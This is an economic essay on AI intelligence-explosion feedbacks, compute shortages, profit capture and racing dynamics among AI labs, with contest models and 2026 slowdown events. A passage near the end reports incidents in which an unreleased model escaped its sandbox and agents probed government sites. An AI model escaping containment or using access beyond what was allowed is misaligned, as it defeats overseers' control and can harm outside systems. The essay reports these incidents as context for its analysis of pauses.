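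Erdil and Barnett think runaway progress in AI research would be about as likely as not if it depended only on researchers' effort, but they doubt that it does. Software efficiency and the compute used for experiments have each grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on the experiments. They also mention that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and equipment in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and that decades of better programming tools have not caused an explosion in research.

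One answer is that the past results of research come from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by under 5% a year, and that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years once AI's share is large. This is a good reason to expect research to matter far more than it has, but it doesn't show that research will matter more than ordinary work, because the same AI could multiply ordinary labour too.

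AI research is also easier to automate than medical research, because almost all of it happens on a computer. Less than two years after Erdil and Barnett wrote, agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they are given. METR also estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Both findings are evidence against the order of events that Erdil and Barnett expected. The failure to invent a training method supports their view, since it suggests that the last part of a researcher's job may take much longer to automate than the rest.

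If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value lies in ordinary jobs, though, that makes AI research more profitable for a provider. Suppose customers pay $1 trillion a year for AI to do ordinary work. Research that makes the model worth 1% more to them is then worth up to $10 billion a year to the provider. If they paid only $100 billion, the same research would be worth up to $1 billion. Erdil and Barnett's best reply is that better models will come mainly from building more data centres, in which case the provider should spend its money on those instead.

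### What a discovery is worth to the company that makes it

Erdil and Barnett also argue that firms keep little of the value their research creates. Suppose a provider discovers a method that earns it an extra $10 billion a month until rivals copy it. The provider earns $60 billion if rivals take six months to copy the method, and $10 billion if they take one month. After that, competition passes the gain on to customers. If the method stays useful for five years, the total gain is $600 billion, and the provider keeps 10% of it in the first case and less than 2% in the second.

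A discovery this valuable would have been impossible in 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was below $6 billion a month. A method that let Anthropic do the same work with 10% less compute would have saved it about $330 million a month, or $2 billion over six months.

Most evidence on how fast methods spread is indirect. Open-weight models took three to ten months to match the best closed ones in 2026, and Narayanan and Kapur found that the leading labs adopted each new method at almost the same time. Rivals can learn a method faster than these lags suggest, because they must train a model with it before it shows up in test scores. But a lab may have used a method in secret for months before releasing the model that revealed it. Some methods are never secret, such as the technique in Owen and Bye's test, which came from a published paper.

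A method that speeds up research can be worth more than the revenue it brings in. If a provider researches twice as fast as its rivals for six months, it does a year's work while they do six months' work. Once the rivals copy the method, they match its speed but stay about three months behind, because the six months of work they are missing takes three months at the new speed.

The ratio r and the speed of copying together affect how a provider divides its compute between research and sales. Better software makes a chip-hour more useful to both researchers and customers. If the value of a 1% improvement rises in proportion to what customers pay for a chip-hour, research becomes more valuable relative to sales exactly when progress speeds up, which happens when r is above 1.

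We can apply this to the competing companies from the previous section, which face an elasticity of demand of 2. Suppose each starts by giving half its compute to research. The table shows the share research would get after ten doublings of software efficiency, again with λ at 0.6. For the last column, we assume that the time rivals take to copy a discovery has fallen from six months at the start to one month, and that a discovery has value only until they copy it.

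| r | Research share if copying takes six months | Research share if copying takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 21% |
| 2 | 97% | 60% |

Faster copying can easily outweigh the feedback. At a ratio of 1.2, shortening the time that discoveries stay exclusive from six months to one month cuts research's share of compute from nearly three quarters to about a fifth.

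Superintelligent AI could make copying faster or slower. A rival's model might work out a method from a few hints about what is possible, which the models in Owen and Bye's test could not do. Researchers now take ideas with them when they change jobs, but if AI does the research, a method might exist only in a company's own data centre, and few people would know enough about it to take it elsewhere.

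## Chips and energy: feedback, shortages and who collects the profit

AI needs chips to run on, however good its software gets. It can add to the supply by designing better chips and by using robots to build more chip factories and power plants. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call these the chip technology and chip production feedbacks, and expect both to start later and run more slowly than the feedback in AI software.

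### AI that designs better chips

In the chip technology feedback loop, AI takes over research and design across the chip industry, including at Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing factories then produce better chips, and AI running on those chips can do more design work.

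A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the world's older chips takes much longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry needs about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If a new design does twice the work of the old one, then after a year half of all chips have the new design, and the world has 50% more computing power than if the factories had kept making the old one. Software that doubled the work of every chip would add 100% as soon as companies installed it. Better printing machines take even longer, because ASML has to build them and TSMC has to install them in its factories.

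Chip research is also harder to automate than AI research. According to Davidson and colleagues, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in companies that don't build AI, so models have little of it to train on. The tasks are more varied, and many experiments need physical equipment.

Measured results so far cover small parts of chip design. Google researchers reported in 2021 that an AI system could arrange the components of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers. Other chip researchers disputed the comparison. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, but Google didn't say how much this improved the chip. AlphaEvolve's measured gains were in software, including a job-scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing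 capacity.

If AI could do all the research, the feedback might be strong, given how much past chip research has achieved. But AI would increase only the thinking that goes into research, not the number of laboratories, so its effect would be smaller than the historical record suggests. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 65% chance that this feedback alone could speed up progress, compared with 50% for software. These estimates, which they call very rough, leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They also think chips could improve about a hundredfold with the current type of technology and about a millionfold before reaching a basic physical limit.

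### AI and robots that build factories and power plants

In the chip production feedback, AI controls robots that mine the raw materials and build and run the factories. This increases the number of chips rather than their quality. This feedback has the longest delay of the three, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues still think this feedback is the most likely to speed up progress by itself, with a chance of about 80%. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, each doubling takes no longer than the last. Any improvement in the robots then makes the next doubling faster. Scarce minerals could slow the doubling, but in the past new technology has more than made up for such scarcity.

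More chips also need more power, which AI could help supply by improving solar panels and building power plants with robots. How fast solar power can grow depends partly on how long a panel takes to produce the energy used to make it. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman put this at under a year for the best panels, and about eight months in sunny deserts. Rapid growth makes it longer, because a factory meant to make panels for ten years would have to recover the energy used to build it much sooner. But he expected better technology to bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month.

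The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated things seem to copy themselves slowly. Simple plants double in days, while large animals take years. Shulman agreed, but thought that much of this trend came from the difficulty of finding food. In six weeks, farmed chickens with plenty to eat grow far bigger than wild adults. He added that people need years of education, while a robot can copy another robot's skills at once. Finding food and learning skills wouldn't slow robots down in the same way, but that doesn't show that a chip factory could be built in a month.

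### What buyers would pay for a chip

Shulman compared the price of a chip with the wages of a skilled worker. An H100 cost about $30,000, and he thought it could do roughly as much calculation as a human brain, though with less memory. If software made the chip as useful as a worker paid $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, which is less than two weeks of continuous work.

The programme's introduction describes a world in which one cent of electricity produces advice or research that now costs hundreds of dollars, so companies scramble to make chips. That figure is for a computer as efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts. An H100 uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour, but this hardly changes the argument.

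A buyer who can turn $2 of chip time into $100 of work would rather pay $3 than go without, and so would every other buyer. If nobody can make more chips quickly, buyers bid up the rent until it equals the value of the least valuable job that still gets a chip.

*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that an H100 able to do a software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour, which is 15 times the market rate. On Shulman's figures, the rent could reach almost $900,000 a year, because he counts $100 for every hour of the year, including nights and weekends.

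The real rent could be much lower, because ten million new software engineers might run out of work worth $250,000 a year each. According to the post, this is doubtful because economists generally believe that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, though such a large and sudden change might be different. One reader replied that the figure could fall to $50,000 once AI had taken over the coding, but that would still be three times the market rate.

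Who gains from a higher rent depends on the supply of chips and on how similar the models are. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 to supply and does work worth $30 to any customer. In a shortage, customers have more of these jobs than the available chips can do.

| Chips | Models | Rent | Price to customer | Chip owner's gain | Provider's gain | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Several identical | $2 | $2 | $0 | $0 | $28 |
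| Plentiful | Only one | $2 | $30 | $0 | $28 | $0 |
| Scarce | Several identical | $30 | $30 | $28 | $0 | $0 |
| Scarce | One better than the rest | $20 | $30 | $18 | $10 | $0 |

In the last row, the second-best model does two thirds as much work per hour, so its provider can't pay more than $20 for a chip. The best provider has to pay only slightly more than that, so it keeps almost all of the other $10.

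The table assumes that everyone rents at today's price. A provider with a three-year contract at $2 would collect the chip owner's gain itself until the contract ran out.

A shortage also makes an efficient model more valuable. If one model needs a chip-hour for a job and its rival needs two, the first saves $2 when chips rent for $2 an hour and $20 when they rent for $20. According to the post, the leading providers would therefore charge a larger premium as chips get more expensive. A newcomer without revenue would find it harder to catch up, and uses that earn little, such as making short videos, would no longer be worth the cost.

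### Why profit goes to the slowest supplier

AI computing needs other inputs besides chips. When demand rises, most of the profit goes to the suppliers of the input whose production can expand least.

Suppose each hour of computing uses a fixed amount of every input. Let s be an input's share of the total cost and η its supply elasticity, the percentage by which suppliers produce more when its price rises by 1%. To get 10% more computing, buyers need 10% more of every input, so the price of each has to rise by 10%/η. The amount this adds to the cost of an hour is proportional to s/η, so

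an input's share of the price rise = (s / η) / (the sum of s / η for all inputs)

The table applies this to the chip-hour that costs $2. The elasticities are made up for illustration.

| Input | Cost per hour | Supply elasticity | Price rise for 10% more | Added cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $1.20 | 0.2 | 50% | 60 cents |
| Building, cooling and staff | $0.66 | 2 | 5% | 3 cents |
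| Electricity | $0.14 | 0.5 | 20% | 3 cents |

Chip suppliers get about 90% of the extra money. But if power companies could hardly expand (a supply elasticity of 0.02), the price of electricity would rise sixfold and add 70 cents an hour. An input that is a small part of the bill can therefore bring in most of the profit if its supply is nearly fixed.

A supplier can also earn a high profit without any shortage if it has no close rivals. The monopolist's markup rule applies to chips as well as to AI models.

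The slowest input might be organisations' ability to rearrange their work around AI, rather than anything physical. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organisations lack this ability more than they lack intelligence. For example, the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records from 2009, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. If they are right, much of the profit will go to hardware suppliers and to companies that are good at putting AI to work. They expect AI providers to keep less, because their customers can switch easily and their suppliers face little competition.

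### Who collected the profit in 2026

Nvidia has earned far more from the AI boom than the companies that train the models. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. This profit was more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

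But Nvidia's gross margin hardly changed, rising from 73.4% a year earlier to 74.8%. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100, so the margin is 75%. If the shortage had let Nvidia double the price, the margin would have risen to 87.5%. Nvidia's profit grew mainly because it sold more, so its large markup looks more like the result of weak competition than of a sudden shortage.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the margin has stayed steady because Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. In their view, the two companies want the market to grow so that they can earn more from it later. Buyers who receive an allocation then get some of the profit from the shortage.

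Rents, which change more freely, rose faster in 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported in April that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, rented for $4.08 an hour, up 48% in 60 days. Large, secure blocks of chips cost more. According to the post on Patel's website, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer chips, or about $11 an hour each, which the post puts at roughly twice the market rate. These increases are large for a machine that gets older every month, but far below fifteenfold.

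TSMC's most advanced factories may be the tightest part of the supply chain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI chips' share of the capacity of N3, one of TSMC's leading manufacturing processes, would rise from 9% in 2025 to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. The rest goes to phones and other devices.

This matters because AI computing has grown mainly by taking capacity from other products. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* splits the roughly threefold yearly growth into better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and capacity taken from other products (1.8 times). Once AI has nearly all the capacity, only the first two sources remain, and growth slows to about 1.7 times a year. The post forecasts that the supply of ASML's machines will limit new factories until at least 2030.

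Memory chips have become scarce too, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the costs of memory and ordinary processors had reached unprecedented levels. Garicano and Saa-Requejo count all three memory makers among the main winners from the shortage, along with TSMC and Nvidia.

Higher memory prices may also be starting to reduce Nvidia's gross margin. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter. Nvidia would then spend 28 to 29 cents of each dollar of revenue on making its products, up from 25. The extra money could be going to memory makers, as we would expect if memory were the harder product to make more of. But Nvidia had just begun shipping a new generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which might cost more to make at first.

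Power companies get the smallest share of the bill but could have a lot of bargaining power. If a provider has H100s idle for lack of electricity, it would pay up to $2 to run one for an hour. That is $1.43 per kilowatt-hour, or 14 times the ten cents assumed earlier. Power companies can't usually charge this much, because regulators or long contracts set many of their prices. The profit is more likely to go to whoever already has a site with a large grid connection.

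### How providers respond

Providers can respond by designing their own chips. At Nvidia's margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs about $7,500 to make. A provider that spent $1 billion designing an equally good chip would recover the money after making about 45,000 of them, fewer than a large data centre holds. Google has designed its own chips for years, and OpenAI has been developing one with the semiconductor company Broadcom.

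Designing its own chips saves a provider Nvidia's markup but doesn't end the shortage, because the new chips need the same factories and memory. The provider also gains more from using its AI to improve chip designs. If AI doubles the performance of an Nvidia chip, Nvidia can charge more for it and keep much of the gain. A provider that owns the design keeps that gain, and its rivals can't buy the chip. Google is therefore better placed to profit from the chip technology feedback than Anthropic, which buys or rents its chips from others.

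A provider can also share in a supplier's profit. In October 2025, Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy in stages up to 160 million of its shares for a cent each, partly in return for installing AMD's chips. If OpenAI's demand makes AMD more valuable, OpenAI gets some of that value.

Long contracts protect a provider from rising rents. If the hourly rent goes from $2 to $4, a provider with a $2 contract saves $2 an hour, but if it drops to $1, the provider overpays by $1 an hour. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments therefore protect it against a shortage but expose it to a glut. Nvidia's similar commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

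To get power, cloud companies have signed long contracts and bought stakes in energy firms. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart, and Amazon invested in X-energy, which develops small reactors. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of a chip-hour that even expensive power is worth buying if it arrives sooner.

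### Could the shortage become a glut?

Shortages often end in gluts when new capacity takes years to build. Each supplier expands when prices are high, but nobody knows how much the others are building until all the new capacity arrives together. Telecommunications companies built far too much capacity this way in the late 1990s.

Suppose a chip-hour rents for $4 and costs $2 to supply, and demand has a price elasticity of 1.25. If suppliers triple their capacity over a few years while demand stays the same, the rent falls to $1.66 and everyone who built or leased at $2 loses money. If demand also doubles, the rent falls only to $2.89 and the expansion is still profitable.

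Shulman explained that TSMC expands cautiously because it has seen many competitors invest too much during a boom and go bankrupt afterwards. ASML could also grow faster if it were confident that demand would last. Their caution prolongs the current shortage but makes a glut less likely. They would be less cautious if superintelligent AI made demand seem certain, which is also when overestimating demand would do the most damage.

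Better software could worsen a chip shortage or cause a glut without any new factories, depending on the elasticity of demand for AI work. Suppose an improvement lets every chip do twice as much work. If the elasticity is 2, the price of the work falls by 29% and each chip-hour earns 41% more than before, so the shortage gets worse. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by 75% and each chip-hour earns half as much. The price of AI work can therefore fall during either a shortage or a glut of chips.

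The post on Patel's website raises an objection to its own forecast. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. They became cheaper, largely because high prices encouraged people to find more metal and use less of it. The post argues that chips are harder to replace and that their supply responds more slowly. That is convincing for the next few years, because factories take a long time to build, but less so for the 2030s.

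Most forecasters in 2026 expected the shortage to last. Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand would exceed supply through 2029. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). But telecommunications companies also had confident forecasts, and Nvidia benefits if customers believe that chips will stay scarce. Unlike the owners of unused cables, AI companies can use their spare chips for research.

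If robots eventually build chip factories quickly, chips will stop being the slowest input to expand. Their price should then fall towards the cost of materials, energy and equipment, and the profit from scarcity would go to the owners of whatever robots can't make more of. Shulman suggests land, minerals, sunlight and the right to release heat, since too much waste heat would warm the planet. These limits are far away, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people now use.

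Those resources may belong to companies other than today's AI companies, possibly in other countries. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven purely by software to favour whoever already owns the chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States. If progress depends on chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. If it depends on building factories and power plants, China and the Gulf states could gain too, because they can build quickly.

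## How firms compete when research is the best use of compute

How much research a provider should do depends partly on how much its rivals do. In their interview, Amodei asked Patel whether a lab gains much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel answered that it does if a competitor is buying $1 trillion.

Providers that compete on price give up profit to their customers. If they instead try to outspend each other on research, that money goes to chip makers, power companies and researchers. Customers then benefit only later, if better models reach them at a price below what the models' work is worth to them.

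### A contest for a prize

Economists describe such a race as a contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Suppose three equal firms compete for a prize worth $900 billion, such as several years as the only seller of superintelligent AI. If each spends $100 billion, each has a one-in-three chance. One firm could then spend another $1 billion and raise its chance by 0.22 percentage points, which is worth about $2 billion. Its rivals can make the same calculation, so spending rises until another $1 billion buys only $1 billion of expected prize. For n firms and a prize of V, this happens when

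each firm's spending = V × (n − 1) / n²

With three firms, each spends $200 billion for a one-in-three chance at a $900 billion prize, so each gains $100 billion on average. The winner gains $700 billion, and the other two lose $200 billion each. The three firms together spend $600 billion, two thirds of the prize.

| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Share of the prize used up | Each expects to gain |
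|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225 billion | $450 billion | 50% | $225 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $600 billion | 67% | $100 billion |
| 4 | $169 billion | $675 billion | 75% | $56 billion |
| 5 | $144 billion | $720 billion | 80% | $36 billion |

The result depends heavily on how much spending improves a firm's chance of winning. In the table, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If it were 2.8 times as likely, three firms would spend $300 billion each, and their total spending would equal the value of the prize. If it were only 1.4 times as likely, because luck mattered more, they would spend $100 billion each.

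Firms also spend less on the race when losing costs them less. Suppose each of the three earns $200 billion from ordinary sales whether it wins or loses, and only the winner gets the other $300 billion. Each then spends $67 billion on the race. So providers should spend much less if they expect superintelligence to leave several similar sellers in the market than if they expect it to leave one.

### Whether the leader or a follower invests more

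The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist's new product replaces its own old one. Suppose a single provider earns $8,000 a day, as in the earlier examples, and a new model would earn $12,000. The provider would gain $4,000 a day by developing the model, while a newcomer that developed it and took over the market would gain $12,000, so the newcomer has more reason to invest.

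This replacement effect is small when the leader is only a few months ahead, because the profit from its old model would soon disappear anyway. A leader that expects rivals to catch up in three months gives up at most three months of profit by replacing its own model. Anthropic, for example, undercut its own Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5 after three weeks, when a company that expected to keep its old profits for years would have waited.

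In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described a reason for a leader to invest more than a newcomer. Suppose a newcomer's equally good model would turn the monopoly into a Cournot market with two sellers. The leader's earnings would fall from $8,000 a day to $2,630, so it would pay up to $5,370 a day to develop that model first and keep the newcomer out. The newcomer would pay at most $2,630 a day to get in. In the contest model, firms spend in proportion to what they have at stake, so the leader would spend about twice as much as the newcomer and win about two thirds of the time.

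Arrow assumed that nobody else would make the discovery if the monopolist didn't. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that somebody else would, which fits AI better. But in their model, the leader needs to invent only once, because a patent then keeps the newcomer out. AI labs rely mostly on secrecy, which doesn't stop a rival from developing the same ability independently, so a leader would have to invent first again with every new model.

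Chips are easier to keep from a rival than ideas are. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre, SpaceXAI could no longer use those chips for its own research. But Anthropic was short of compute, so it had good reason to rent the chips even if it didn't care about keeping them from SpaceXAI.

Price competition also affects how hard firms race. Philippe Aghion and four colleagues explained in 2005 that its effect depends on how close the firms' technologies are. Suppose two firms with equally good models keep prices high together and earn $4,000 a day each, and that a firm with a better model would earn $5,000. Getting ahead is then worth $1,000 a day. If the two firms compete as Bertrand described, they earn nothing while their models are equally good, so getting ahead is worth $5,000 a day.

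Tough price competition makes research less attractive to a firm that is behind. Catching up would earn the firm $4,000 a day if prices stayed high, but nothing if catching up started a price war. In data on British firms from 1973 to 1994, Aghion and his colleagues found that patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that the price war of 2026 probably made them race harder. It also gave companies further behind less to gain from catching up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. SpaceXAI's decision to rent chips to a rival is what we would expect from a company discouraged from trying to catch up.

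### The training treadmill

Amodei described to Patel how a lab can lose money even though each of its models is profitable. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion after covering its training cost. But in the same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company loses $7 billion that year.

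The company's result depends on how fast training costs grow. If this year's model cost T to train and the next costs g times as much, then with Amodei's other figures

company's result = 4T − T − gT = (3 − g) × T

| The next model costs | Result if this year's model cost $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | −$7 billion |
| 3 times as much | $0 |
| 2.4 times as much | +$0.6 billion |
| The same | +$2 billion |

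Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training costs have multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a company with Amodei's margins and one new model a year would make a small profit before expenses other than compute. Amodei's tenfold increase is for a company growing much faster.

Patel objected that this margin lasts only while the lab's model is better than the alternatives. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he guessed that a lab would stop making money three months after it stopped training bigger models. In Amodei's example, the model earns $250 million a month above its running costs, so it needs four months to repay its $1 billion training cost. If rivals caught up after three months and competition removed the markup, the lab would recover only $750 million.

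Slower progress at the frontier might not help the labs either. Patel argued that distillation and easy switching would then let open-weight models catch up and reduce the labs' margins. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

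*Unit economics vs. the singularity*, an essay adapted from a reply to Patel's question, predicted that Anthropic would have its first profitable quarter because its revenue was growing faster than all its costs. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but made a loss again in the third. The essay also says, as Patel does, that margins would shrink if progress slowed. Anthropic's profit margin might then be closer to Walmart's 3% than to Microsoft's 43%.

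Amodei answered that training costs can't outgrow the economy for long. He estimated that the industry's compute was tripling every year and might reach 300 gigawatts by 2029. At his rough figure of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Another four or five years of tripling would push the cost above world output, even if the economy grew by 20% a year. Long before then, each new model would have to cost about as much to train as the last.

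A shortage of chips could end the cycle sooner. According to the forecast on Patel's website, the growth of AI computing will slow to about 1.7 times a year. If training costs grew at that rate, the company in the table would make $1.3 billion. A shortage would be better for the labs than running out of ideas, because it would slow their imitators too.

### When a lead grows and when rivals catch up

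The provider with the best model can also use it for research, which may widen its lead further. Rivals narrow the lead by copying the provider's methods and training on its model's outputs. The lead grows if research adds to it faster than rivals reduce it.

We can roughly estimate the leader's advantage from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If that speed-up had built up steadily over the previous year, a lab whose models were three months older would work at about 1.5 times the old speed instead of 1.7. Each month it would fall further behind by about five days' worth of work at the old speed, or roughly 6% of its three-month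 gap.

| Lead grows through better AI each month | Rivals copy each month | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | Halves in about 17 months |
| 6% | 3% | Doubles in about 23 months |
| 30% | 10% | Doubles in less than 4 months |

The last row shows what superintelligent AI might do if it gave its owner five times the advantage that a lead brought in 2026.

For a lead to keep growing, AI must do much of the research, and a shortage of experiments must not cancel out the benefit of better researchers. The leader must also keep its methods secret and have enough chips, which a better model helps pay for by bringing in more revenue. Keeping the best model from customers would make it harder to distil, as the next section discusses.

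Rivals are more likely to catch up when they can buy the leader's outputs, hire its staff or read about its methods, and when something slows the leader's progress more than theirs. Easy switching between providers also helps them, because a follower that catches up can win customers immediately and spend the revenue on its own research.

In late 2026, rivals could still catch up with the leading firms. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader of that post, RogerDearnaley, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind as a result. If so, copying has already become slower, just as AI is contributing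 more to research.

### Who can afford to stay in the race

So far we have assumed that every firm can spend as much as it likes. Suppose one of the three firms can raise only $100 billion. Its rivals then do best by spending $217 billion each. The poorer firm's chance of winning falls from 33% to 19%, and each rival's expected gain rises from $100 billion to $149 billion.

Firms can fund AI research with money from customers, investors or a parent company. Google can use its advertising profits, so a bad year for AI sales wouldn't force it out of the competition. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, analysts expected the four largest cloud companies to invest $665 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have to convince outsiders that the potential payoff justifies the cost, and growing sales are their best evidence. Chinese developers have much less private funding. Garicano and Saa-Requejo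 put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

Money alone isn't enough, as Meta and xAI found. A provider can also spend too much. When Patel brought up a competitor with $1 trillion of compute, Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

In the contest model, a lab that spends $300 billion against a rival's $1 trillion has a 23% chance of winning if both survive. If the rival has a 35% chance of going bankrupt before the race ends, the two labs are equally likely to win. Patel's advice to match the competitor is therefore better against Google, and Amodei's caution is better against a company that relies on borrowed money.

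### What it costs to slow down

A provider that cuts its own research reduces its chance of winning, but a small cut reduces that chance surprisingly little. The table starts from the three firms that spend $200 billion each.

| Change in spending | Expected gain of a firm that cuts | Expected gain of each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | $100 billion |
| One firm cuts 10% | $99 billion | $110 billion |
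| One firm cuts 50% | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| One firm stops | $0 | $250 billion |
| All three cut 10% | $120 billion | – |
| All three cut 50% | $200 billion | – |

A firm that cuts the last few billion dollars of its research spending loses almost nothing, because that money was barely worth spending, but a firm that stops research altogether gives up its whole expected gain. If all three firms cut back together, each saves money and keeps the same chance of winning. We therefore expect firms to make small cuts on their own but to want large cuts only if the others make them too. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well.

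Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported a second pause, which lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both pauses followed incidents, so they are weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up without an incident.

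Anthropic's slowdown is a better test of restraint, because no incident prompted it. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

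Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post were less sure that the delay set Anthropic back at all. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training.

Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers. In the stylised company from Amodei's interview, moving a tenth of research compute to customers loses $15.8 billion of research value but brings in $15 billion of revenue, a net loss of $0.8 billion. A pause in training costs even less if customers are already waiting for chips. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was so short of compute, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

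### How much time the slowdowns buy

The forecasts suggest that these measures slow research much less than they slow products. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run will start with better ones.

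The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expected the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept it in place as AI took over research. Amodei proposed legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

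Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the delays are small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their results aren't independent support for Lifland's figures.

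By these estimates, Anthropic gave up little of its chance of winning, as the contest model predicts. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near the edge of a canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

### Why a joint slowdown is difficult

The labs showed more interest in slowing down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that on September 12, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. But each would gain by breaking an agreement that the others kept. If three firms agreed to spend $20 billion each, each would expect to gain $280 billion. If one secretly spent $150 billion instead, it would have a 79% chance of winning and would expect to gain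 about $560 billion.

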